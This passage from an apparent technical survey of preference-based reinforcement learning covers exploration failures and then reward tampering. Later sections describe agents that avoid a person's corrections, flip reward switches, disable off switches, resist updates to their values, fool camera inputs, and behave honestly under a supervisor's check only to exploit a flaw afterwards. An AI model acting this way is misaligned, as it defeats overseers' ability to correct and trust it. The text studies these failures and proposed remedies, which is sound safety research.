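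The finished agent is also hard to check before it acts for real. In principle, people could watch it inside the dynamics model and approve it first, but Rahtz and colleagues couldn't do this because their model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode. The reward model's error on held-out curves didn't predict the agent's performance well either, so they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. They point out that this would not be an option in the real world.

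More human answers can't make up for a poor dynamics model. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has a fixed set of recordings, cannot act, and can only ask people questions. For comparisons of recorded clips, they proved a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out slowly growing factors, it has the form

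$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{A}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

where $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ the number of comparisons. $A$ is large when the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour poorly. If both terms start at 1, four times as many comparisons bring the bound from 2 down to 1.5, and no number of comparisons brings it below 1.

Sim-OPRL collects feedback on simulated clips. In the paper that introduced it, this worked better than collecting feedback on recorded clips. The method simulates behaviour that could still turn out to be the best, because it is optimistic about the reward, but avoids situations that the recordings don't cover, because it is pessimistic about the dynamics. The final policy maximises the predicted reward minus penalties for uncertainty in the reward and dynamics models. The dynamics penalty at each step is the largest difference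 between any two transition models that fit the data, multiplied by the largest possible reward.

In the row, recordings of an agent that always walked left include no step right from s5. One plausible model predicts that the agent leaves after this step, and another predicts that the agent stays put. These predictions differ by 2, the maximum, and the largest possible reward is 2, so the penalty is 4. The policy therefore takes the left exit for a reward of 1, even if people have made clear that they prefer the right one. Only a real step right from s5 would remove the penalty.

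## Settling too early on a half-learned reward

Unlike an agent working from fixed recordings, an agent that still acts in its environment can try the right-hand exit, but it may never do so if the first rough version of its reward model leads it left.

### How an early error lasts

Suppose a person always values the left exit of the row at 1 and the right exit at 2, and every episode starts in s1. The best plan is to walk right, which is worth 1.31 after discounting. An untrained agent moves at random and reaches the right exit from s1 in one episode out of six. Training can then go wrong as follows.

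1. The system takes its first clips from four episodes. There is a 48% chance that none of them shows the right exit.
2. The person prefers clips that end at the left exit to clips of aimless wandering. The reward model learns to give that exit 1 and everything else 0.
3. The agent trains on these scores and walks left.
4. The next clips all come from an agent that leaves by the left exit. The person compares quick exits with slow ones and prefers the quick ones.
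5. The reward model fits these answers too, and the agent goes left more reliably.

The person has answered every question correctly, and the reward model predicts every answer. It would also do well on held-out comparisons, because those are drawn from the same agent's behavior. After an ordinary reward update, the reward model is correct and the agent is slow to adapt, whereas here the reward model never receives the correction.

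An agent can get stuck like this for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. It may never reach the better behaviour. Its buffer may already contain examples of the better behaviour, but its networks have fitted the early data so closely that they no longer learn from those examples. People may also be judging clips of things the agent has stopped doing, so their answers don't correct what it does now.

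### Randomness, pre-training and bonuses for disagreement

SAC's bonus for randomness is meant to keep the agent exploring, but it does very little in the row. With the faulty reward model and a temperature of 0.1, a fully trained SAC agent steps right 18% of the time in s1, but only 0.07% of the time in s5, where stepping right ends the episode with a predicted reward of 0. About one in 300,000 episodes starting from s1 ends at the right exit. The bonus rewards varied actions at each step, and these rarely produce a long run of steps in one direction.

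Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, note that random exploration can take exponentially long to reach a distant reward. If an agent must choose correctly between two options twenty times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start, choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

PEBBLE's exploratory pre-training addresses this before the first comparison. For 10,000 steps, the agent's only reward is

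$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s_t$ in the buffer. The reward is high in places where the agent has few neighbouring records, so it spreads out. Lee and colleagues give a second reason for this phase: clips of random twitching are hard for a person to judge. Adding the same phase to a PPO agent improved its results on the walker and the four-legged robot, so the benefit doesn't depend on SAC. But the phase ends before any comparison. If it misses something, the agent afterwards has only its reward model and its randomness to lead it there.

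RUNE keeps an exploration bonus during reward learning. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained three reward networks from different random starting weights on the same comparisons. The agent's reward is their average plus a bonus for their disagreement:

$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

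$\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is the standard deviation of the three predictions, which tends to be large where people have given few judgments. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training, halving about every 6,900 steps when $\rho = 0.0001$, one of the three values tested. RUNE relabels both the bonus and the predicted reward in the buffer after every reward update.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE and measured the success rate at the end of training, with a scripted teacher and five runs per setting.

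| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |

The gains are consistent, but some standard deviations are as large as 45 percentage points, so any single row is weak evidence. Bonuses for rarely visited states, for disagreement among dynamics models and for prediction error also sped up PEBBLE, though less than RUNE did. In a door-opening test, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true reward.

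The bonus is at most about 0.05 per step because the networks' outputs lie between −1 and 1. In the row, five steps to the right would give a total bonus of about 0.2 at a discount of 0.9, and the agent would still take the left exit for 1. At 0.99, the discount in RUNE's experiments, an agent that stayed where the networks disagreed could collect a total bonus of up to 5, or less if the weight decayed or new comparisons settled the disagreement. RUNE also depends on the networks disagreeing. Three similar networks trained on the same answers can all extrapolate in the same wrong way, and the agent then gets no bonus where it most needs one.

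### Networks that stop learning from new data

An agent can explore enough and still not improve. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that harms later learning.

Replay contributes to early settling. If an agent keeps every transition and samples uniformly, it trains more on older transitions because they have had more chances to be drawn. By step 1,000,000, it has trained on a transition from step 10,000 about 6.6 times as often as on one from step 500,000. When the agent is also learning its reward, much of that early training used the reward model when it was least accurate.

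To show the effect at its most extreme, Nikishin and colleagues let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions on a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to run. They updated the agent's networks 100,000 times on those transitions, then resumed normal training. After almost a million new transitions, the agent had still not recovered.

A second experiment tested whether bad data or bad learning caused the failure. A SAC agent that made nine updates per step failed on the same task. The researchers gave its buffer to an identical agent with fresh networks, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. So the first agent had collected enough good data but couldn't learn from it. In a task with rare rewards, another agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded episodes and had still learned nothing.

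Their remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network weights periodically and keep the buffer. They reset all of SAC's weights every 200,000 steps. Averaged over the simulated control tasks, with outlying runs left out, its score rose from 501 to 656. DrQ, a related agent that learns from images, rose from 569 to 762. The confidence intervals for SAC overlap (389–609 and 549–753), but those for DrQ don't. Resets helped most when the agent trained heavily on each transition, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance. On some tasks, such as making the cheetah run, they only caused short drops in performance. Emptying the buffer as well greatly reduced performance. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the buffer works as a model of the world, which the agent keeps when a reset erases its old behaviour.

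Those experiments used fixed rewards, so they don't measure what resets do for an agent with a learned reward. But in the row, after the reward of the left exit fell from 4 to 1, correcting the old values took eleven sweeps, while starting from zero took five. This suggests that a reset just after a large downward reward update could reduce training, as long as the system also relabels the buffer.

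But resetting the agent's networks doesn't add missing data. If the agent has never taken the right-hand exit, its new networks will learn from the same buffer and the same reward model to walk left again. The reset also leaves the reward model unchanged, though it too is a network trained on early data.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has given up

PEBBLE draws its clips from the replay buffer, which may include behaviour the agent abandoned long ago. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this wastes many comparisons. They set out to explain why, in earlier work, choosing the pairs that look most informative for the reward model often helped little more than choosing pairs at random.

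In a simple navigation task with a budget of eight comparisons, most of the clips the system picked lay outside the area the agent currently visited, whether it picked them at random or by disagreement between reward networks. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they didn't help the agent with its next steps. Choosing clips only from recent behaviour worked much better.

The QPA agent builds on PEBBLE with three changes. It takes the pairs to be judged only from recent episodes, usually the last ten. It draws half of each training batch from those same episodes. It also cuts shorter clips out of each judged pair to give the reward model more training examples. QPA uses a single reward network and chooses pairs at random. The table shows average returns at the end of training over five runs.

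| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |

QPA also scored higher than PEBBLE on three robot-arm tasks, but the gaps of 5 to 7 percentage points are small compared with the variation between runs. When Hu and colleagues changed only the choice of clips, PEBBLE still improved considerably on all three tasks they tried.

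The result conflicts with the advice to explore. Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer, hoping to find better behaviour, but performance fell. Their explanation is that old clips show high-reward behaviour only by chance, and a small budget allows too few questions to rely on finding it.

They support the method with a bound on the error in the critic's values. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the reward model on the states and actions the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ the critic's own average error there. The average gap between the critic's values and the policy's true values is then at most

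$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

At a discount of 0.99, this multiplies the reward error by 100, so accuracy on the agent's own path matters a great deal. But the bound covers only the current policy. If an agent always walks left in the row, its reward model and trained critic have no error on its path, so the bound is 0 even though the agent misses the better exit.

Asking about recent behaviour therefore suits tasks where the agent can improve step by step. Most of these benchmarks are like this, since a slightly faster walk earns slightly more reward. In the row, these questions would keep the agent stuck. Even if an early episode had ended at the right exit, that clip would no longer appear in the questions after ten more episodes.

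### Exploring before anyone gives a reward

An agent with a separate dynamics model can avoid the loop by collecting its data before a reward exists. Jin and colleagues worked out how much data this takes. In the first phase of their setting, the agent acts and records transitions without seeing any reward. In the second, it receives a reward function and must use only these transitions to compute a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one.

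For each state and time step, their algorithm gives a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and runs an existing learning method to find policies that get there. Once there, the agent picks its action at random. The algorithm then replays a random mixture of all these policies and estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded transitions. In the row, a reward for being in s5 would send the agent right, and half of its random actions in s5 would take the right exit.

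Some states are almost impossible to reach under any policy. The algorithm ignores them, because they can hardly affect the return.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the method needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring smaller terms. Jin and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$. When the reward is known in advance, about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough. Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by at least a factor of $S$, which is 5 in the row and 10,000 in an environment with 10,000 states.

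In return, the same recordings serve any number of later rewards, including rewards that someone chooses after seeing how the agent did on earlier ones. Going by how the lower bounds grow with the number of states, exploring once would take less exploration in total than exploring afresh for each reward after roughly $S$ rewards. A real agent reuses some data between rewards, so the number would be higher.

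The theorem assumes few enough states to visit one by one, fixed dynamics, and a complete reward function in the second phase. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two phases from tables to environments described by linear functions of features. However, people give comparisons rather than a complete reward function.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fill that gap. Their agent first learns a dynamics model without reward. It then uses the model to choose pairs of policies to show to people, picking in each round the pair that maximises

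$$\lVert \hat\phi(\pi^0) - \hat\phi(\pi^1) \rVert_{\hat\Sigma^{-1}}$$

Here $\hat\phi(\pi)$ is the model's predicted total of each reward feature under policy $\pi$, and the matrix $\hat\Sigma$ records which differences earlier pairs have covered. The score is large for pairs that differ in a way no earlier pair did. The system fits a reward and computes a policy only after the agent has run all the chosen policies and people have compared the results in one batch.

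In the row, with one feature for each exit, the first pair would be "always left" and "always right", so the person would see both exits in the first question. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who values the left exit at 1 and the right exit at 2 picks the right one 73% of the time. After eleven such comparisons, there is a 95% chance that most answers favour the right exit.

Leaving out logarithms and the sizes of the features and weights, the guarantee needs a number of comparisons that grows as

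$$\frac{\kappa^2 H^5 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of reward features at each step. The factor $\kappa$ measures how little an answer reveals when one clip is far better than the other. If total rewards can differ by at most 2, $\kappa$ is about 9.5, and if they can differ by 10, it is about 22,000. In that second case, people would pick the better clip almost every time, and their answers would say very little about how much better it was.

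The number of comparisons doesn't depend on how complicated the dynamics are, because people only have to answer enough questions to determine the reward, and the agent can learn the dynamics on its own. But this saves human effort only if the reward depends on few features. With one feature for every state and action, $d^2$ is 100 in the row and grows with the square of the number of states.

Zhan and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the dynamics model is accurate on average for every policy the agent might consider. Nobody can guarantee the last assumption for a robot.

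Liu and colleagues take a similar approach, but without guarantees. Their method, MoP-RL, collected 5,000 exploratory trajectories before making its first preference query when teaching a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip. Plan2Explore's uneven scores showed that such exploration doesn't prepare an agent equally well for every task.

### When a dynamics model doesn't help

A dynamics model doesn't prevent an agent from settling too early if the agent collects its data while it learns the reward. If the agent follows an early reward estimate to the left exit, its data has no step right from s5, the same gap as in the fixed recordings. If its dynamics model then predicts that step wrongly, no simulated sequence reaches the right exit, and a better reward model can't change the plan.

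A planner can even explore less than SAC. With the faulty reward model, an exact planner in s1 takes the left exit every time, while SAC occasionally steps right. This may partly explain why the plain planner tested by Nabail and colleagues almost always failed on Sweep Into, where RUNE did much better.

Nabail and colleagues' own agent, UBP2, starts with no recorded data and no trained models, and it plans optimistically. It learns several versions each of the reward model, the dynamics model and the value function. A simulated sequence of $H$ steps gets the score

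$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

where $\mu^r$ and $\mu^q$ are the average predicted reward and value, and $\sigma^r$, $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^q$ are the uncertainties about reward, dynamics and value. The system adjusts the weights $\lambda$ during training. In the row, suppose each of the five steps to the right carries the same bonus $b$. Walking right is then worth about $4.1b$ at a discount of 0.9, so the planner leaves the left exit behind once $b$ exceeds 0.24. A single trip to the right exit supplies the missing transition and a clip for a person to judge.

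On the ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2 averaged 76.1% success over training, well above both the plain planner and RUNE. The gains were largest on the harder tasks, such as Drawer Open (77.7% against the planner's 43.7%) and Sweep Into (36.4% against 1.1%). Nabail and colleagues also tested UBP2 with one component removed at a time.

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5% |
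| Without the value bonus | 74.3% |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| Without the optimistic choice of comparisons | 69.3% |
| Without any of these (the plain planner) | 62.6% |

The reward bonus, RUNE's entire method, made almost no difference once the other bonuses were in place, and the dynamics bonus mattered more. That fits the problem in the row of states, where the planner has to learn what happens after a step right from s5 before any reward for that step can affect its plan. Each ablation used five runs and the results varied a lot between tasks, so the order of the table's middle rows is uncertain.

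UBP2 departs from Hu and colleagues' advice by ranking pairs from the entire buffer, not just recent ones. It favours clips whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. The two methods may still pick similar clips, since an agent mostly does what its reward model scores highly, but a clip of the right exit could stay in UBP2's pool throughout training.

Optimism is also risky outside a simulator, for example in a car or a robot working near people. Sim-OPRL penalises uncertain dynamics, whereas UBP2 adds a bonus for them, so its agent seeks them out. Nabail and colleagues proved that UBP2's average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the proof assumes well-calibrated uncertainties, a planner that always finds the best plan, and value-function errors that become small enough over time.

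Exploration also stops when the comparison budget runs out. UBP2 then switches from planning to its learned policy, which has no uncertainty bonus, and the reward model gets no more corrections.

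## Agents that steer their own reward learning

An agent can miss a correction to its reward model by accident, because it never visits the states where the model is wrong. It can also avoid the correction because doing so increases its reward. The reward is learned from human feedback, which the agent's actions affect, so an agent that maximises future reward can gain by influencing what people tell it.

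In the row, suppose the reward model gives 4 for the left exit and 2 for the right one, while the person thinks the left exit should count for 1. The person stands at s2 and corrects the reward model when the agent passes. A side path from s3 to s1 avoids s2 but takes three steps instead of two. If an agent in s3 goes through s2, the person lowers the 4 to 1, and the agent's best plan is then to turn round and walk to the right exit. That whole trip is worth 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31. The side path leaves the reward model uncorrected and is worth 0.9³ × 4 = 2.92, so an agent that maximises the reward it will receive takes the side path. By the person's own rewards, the side path is worth only 0.73, while walking straight to the right exit is worth 1.62.

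### Riggable and uninfluenceable processes

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when a learning agent has an incentive to steer its own reward learning. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to follow and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because the banker's is easier to satisfy.

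Let $h$ be the complete record of the agent's actions and observations. A reward-learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability once the record is complete. The average reward function after $h$ is then

$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

The process is unriggable if the expected value of this average,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h),$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow, both at the start and from any later point. Here $\xi$ is the prior, meaning the probabilities the agent first gives to the possible environments. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable, and the agent can push the result towards a reward function that suits it.

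Uninfluenceable processes meet a stricter condition:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

A fixed rule $\eta$ determines the right reward function for each possible environment $\mu$. The agent's record only helps it work out which environment it is in. The child's question can be any of these kinds, depending on the parents.

| What the child knows beforehand | Kind of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
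|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | uninfluenceable | none, since both parents reveal the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | unriggable but influenceable | the odds stay at 50:50, but the choice decides whose answer counts |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable | the child picks its own career |

The coin-toss case fails the stricter condition because of the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker's reward. This environment is still possible at that point, so the right reward in it must be the banker's. By the same reasoning, if the child instead hears "doctor" from the father, the right reward must be the doctor's, so no single reward can be right in this environment.

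A reward-learning process can be unsafe even when the agent can't change the odds of each reward function. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, where a coin toss decides which colour it plays and which side it gets rewarded for. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

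Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse also holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough, but it can require odd rewards. For the coin-toss child, the right reward when both parents say "banker" becomes 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. When the parents disagree, it becomes half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward is exactly the banker's reward. The child's best behaviour is the same under this description.

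A riggable process can also make an agent do something that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under either reward function. The child asks the mother, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father earns only 1. But asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker reward (10 against 9) and the doctor reward (1 against 0). An optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this.

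### The parent-advice experiments

Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents on a grid version of the example. Money lies one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money gives 10 under the banker's reward, the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor's, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent's reward function is the average of the two until it reaches a parent, whose answer then sets the reward function for good.

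For comparison, each setting also had a counterfactual agent. Whatever this agent actually did, its reward function was the one it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. The researchers therefore treated the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Correct reward it earns | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | takes the money at once: 9.9 |
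| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Each a separate coin toss | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | asks the mother: 5.0 |
| The same, either answer equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first setting, the agent can predict the mother's answer, but its reward function changes only when it hears that answer, so it takes four extra steps to walk to her and back. In the second, asking either parent would reduce its reward to 1, the reward for becoming a doctor. It avoids both parents, keeps a reward function that weights the two careers equally, and values the money at 5, half of the full 10. In the third, the agent goes to the father because that saves two steps, and it pursues the wrong career when the parents disagree.

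All these agents used Q-learning, a model-free method that keeps a table of action values. The table had 36 entries for each action, one for every combination of 12 squares and 3 beliefs about the reward, so the agents could learn the value of changing their beliefs. The counterfactual agents used the same algorithm and avoided the problem, which means the objective caused it. A planner with a perfect dynamics model and the standard objective would also make the pointless trip to the mother, and would make it sooner.

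Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. This includes any agent whose reward model receives new comparisons during training. Whether the agent exploits this depends on which reward function it uses to score future outcomes.

### Predicting the reward signal or scoring predicted states

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) compared several answers to that question in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the agent's reward, which excludes cases where the agent merely finds a loophole in a badly written reward function.

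The test case is a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The intended task is to collect diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. A user on the agent's route corrects the reward function when the agent passes. Two other squares are switches: one flips the sign of the reward for rocks and the other for diamonds. The agent can therefore avoid the correction or change its own reward.

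A planner at time $t$ can score a policy in two ways. Let $\Theta_i$ be the reward function in force at time $i$, and $S_i$ the state:

$$V_{\text{signal}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i>t} R(S_i;\Theta_i)\Big], \qquad V_{\text{current}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i>t} R(S_i;\Theta_t)\Big]$$

The first planner predicts its future reward signal. It flips the diamond switch because doing so raises that signal, as it then gets reward for diamonds as well as rocks. The second planner predicts future states and scores them all with its current reward function, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. A later change to the reward function can't raise this score directly.

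The second planner may still interfere, because its future reward function will determine its future actions. If it predicts this, it will try to keep its present reward function so that those actions serve its present aims. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe a variant that ignores the effect of its future reward function on its actions, and chooses each action as if its present reward function would stay the same for the rest of the episode. This variant has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it heads for the rocks, meets the user on the way, and collects diamonds from then on.

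Two other designs, both uninfluenceable, plan for corrections without resisting them. A direct learner treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. A counterfactual agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there.

The table also applies each design to the row from s3, but now stepping into s4 trips a switch that multiplies every later reward by ten. The direct learner initially assigns equal probability to 4 and 1 as the person's value for the left exit. The last column uses the person's own rewards.

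| Agent | Rocks and diamonds | Row, starting in s3 | Worth to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts its reward signal | makes both kinds of object pay, collects both | trips the switch, returns, takes the side path to the left exit | 0.59 |
| Current reward, anticipates later changes | avoids the user, collects rocks | takes the side path to the left exit | 0.73 |
| Current reward, ignores later changes | meets the user, collects diamonds | enters s2, gets corrected, walks to the right exit | 1.31 |
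| Direct learner | visits the user at once, collects diamonds | goes to s2 to find out, walks to the right exit | 1.31 |
| Counterfactual | predicts the correction, collects diamonds | walks straight to the right exit | 1.62 |

Everitt and colleagues derived the results for rocks and diamonds by analyzing optimal agents, not by training any. The result for the variant that ignores changes assumes that the reward function affects the environment only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states, not the reward function itself. The variant that anticipates changes also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the environment works. Otherwise the agent might alter the reward function to learn something from the user's reaction. An agent might also change its reward function to persuade others that it will cooperate, which breaks the first assumption.

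MoP-RL always plans with its latest reward model, so it already works much like the variant that ignores future changes to that model. Its separate dynamics model makes that variant's objective easy to compute, because the planner never has to predict what the reward model will become.

That variant has weaknesses too. It doesn't seek feedback or protect its reward function from accidents, and it may spend many steps moving rocks into the goal area and then have to take them out again. The other designs plan ahead for corrections, but they are harder to build. A direct learner needs a formula for how feedback relates to the intended reward, and nobody can fit that formula to data because the agent never observes the intended reward. If the formula is wrong, the agent may dismiss good corrections as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that the person wouldn't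 have made under the safe policy. Both also have a motive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues note that this could lead them to force the user to answer questions.

One proposed agent learns about the reward in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace that process without the agent resisting.

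### Fooling the reward function's inputs

An agent can feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only four squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds in that view. The agent can visit a certain square to tape a picture of a diamond over part of its camera. With four such pictures in place, it gets the maximum reward in the goal area without any real diamonds.

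A model-based agent allows a remedy that a plain model-free agent doesn't. Everitt and colleagues build on Bill Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. In the grid, a fifth picture removes the others and restores the view, so a model that predicts future images accurately must keep track of where the real diamonds are even while the pictures cover them. A reward function that takes this internal state as input can ignore the pictures.

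The reward function must interpret the model's internal state correctly, but retraining the model can change how it encodes that state. Suppose one version of the model encodes 90% confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1) and the next version encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the first version would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent with a latent dynamics model therefore needs its reward model refitted, or at least checked, whenever its encoder changes, because the two models share an encoding even though they predict different things.

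### Q-learning and Sarsa under interruption

Everitt and colleagues suggest that some model-free agents may by nature ignore future reward changes, while others anticipate them. As evidence, they cite *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which studies agents whose chosen actions a supervisor sometimes overrides.

The algorithms differ in their learning targets. Q-learning uses the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the agent gets to take it. Empirical Sarsa replaces the best next action with the one the agent carried out, even if that action was an override, and virtual Sarsa replaces it with a fresh sample from the agent's own policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that, in the tabular case, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for an environment without overrides. Empirical Sarsa, when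 it converges, takes future overrides into account.

They tested this in three small environments. In the first, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Exploiting a flaw gives a reward of 1 in the simulation and 3 in the real task, while doing the task honestly gives 0 and 2. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation and, if it exploits the flaw there, forces it to abort, with a reward of −3. In the second, the agent can disable a switch that lets a supervisor stop it. In the third, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. The researchers also tested evolution strategies, which adjust the whole policy directly to raise total reward.

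| Algorithm | Real task with supervisor | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | exploits in both places, and the supervisor stops it | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | chooses the simulation and exploits there | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | behaves honestly in simulation, exploits in the real task | yes | no |

Evolution strategies earned the most reward but behaved the worst, because the policy passed the supervisor's check and then exploited the flaw. All these algorithms are model-free, so the lack of a dynamics model doesn't determine whether an agent tampers. Ignoring overrides protects the off switch, but the whisky example shows that it also lets an agent damage itself.

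SAC trains its critic on next actions sampled from its current policy, as virtual Sarsa does, so it should also tend to ignore interruptions. Langlois and Everitt did not test SAC, and their proofs cover tabular agents, not neural networks. They also studied overridden actions, not changing rewards. PEBBLE's relabelling suggests a similar result for changing rewards, because the critic cannot credit a route for having left the old reward model in place. An agent that learned from whole episodes of rewards as it received them could learn that trips by the side path score higher.

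### What a planner's values track

The analysis above describes agents that fully optimise a stated objective, which many trained agents may not do. A planner with a learned reward model and value function chooses the plans that these functions score highly, and the reward signal affects its choices only by adjusting the functions afterwards. The agent therefore pursues whatever its learned functions score highly, which need not be the reward signal.

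In the row, a planner that has never entered s4 has no record of the switch, so nothing in its reward model favours going there. If it reaches the switch by chance and then receives 40 at the left exit, training may increase the value it assigns to the exit, to the switch, or, if the agent can observe its own reward, to the sight of a large number. The outcome depends on the network's features and on what the agent has experienced. An agent could therefore be weakly attracted to its reward signal while also having many other values.

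This makes one kind of tampering less likely but may make another more likely. A planner that models its own training could foresee that an update will change its values and resist the update, as the agent that anticipates changes does in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. It could do so even if nobody gave it the objective of resisting updates.

### Agents that had a tamper action

Two experiments from November 2026 gave agents an easy way to alter their own internal reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a bounded reward for relieving internal needs in DoorKey, a grid where they must pick up a key and open a door. One extra action relieved the needs directly. Agents with this action reached the key in 73–92% of episodes but unlocked the door in just 14–17%, and most episodes ran close to the 640-step limit. They collected 0.71–0.74 internal reward out of a possible 0.75.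 Agents that lacked the action and solved the task in every run collected 0.56–0.74, so internal reward barely indicated whether agents had solved the task.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) added an action that reset an internal reward found by automated search. The agents' average learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. Near the end of training, the agents used the reset on only 7.9% of their steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. A shortcut can therefore ruin learning even if the agent doesn't use it often. These rewards did not come from people, so the two experiments show what access to the reward channel can do, but not how agents would treat a human judge.

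### Putting the current-reward idea into model-free agents

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a version of current-reward optimisation around two model-free algorithms, DDQN and TD3. Their method, MCVL, checks new experience before the agent learns from it:

1. The agent takes a step. If the reward is close to what its learned reward model predicted, the step goes into the replay buffer as usual.
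2. Otherwise, the system makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step in its buffer and one without.
3. It simulates the behaviour of both copies and scores it with the agent's current reward model and action values, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It keeps the new step only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well.

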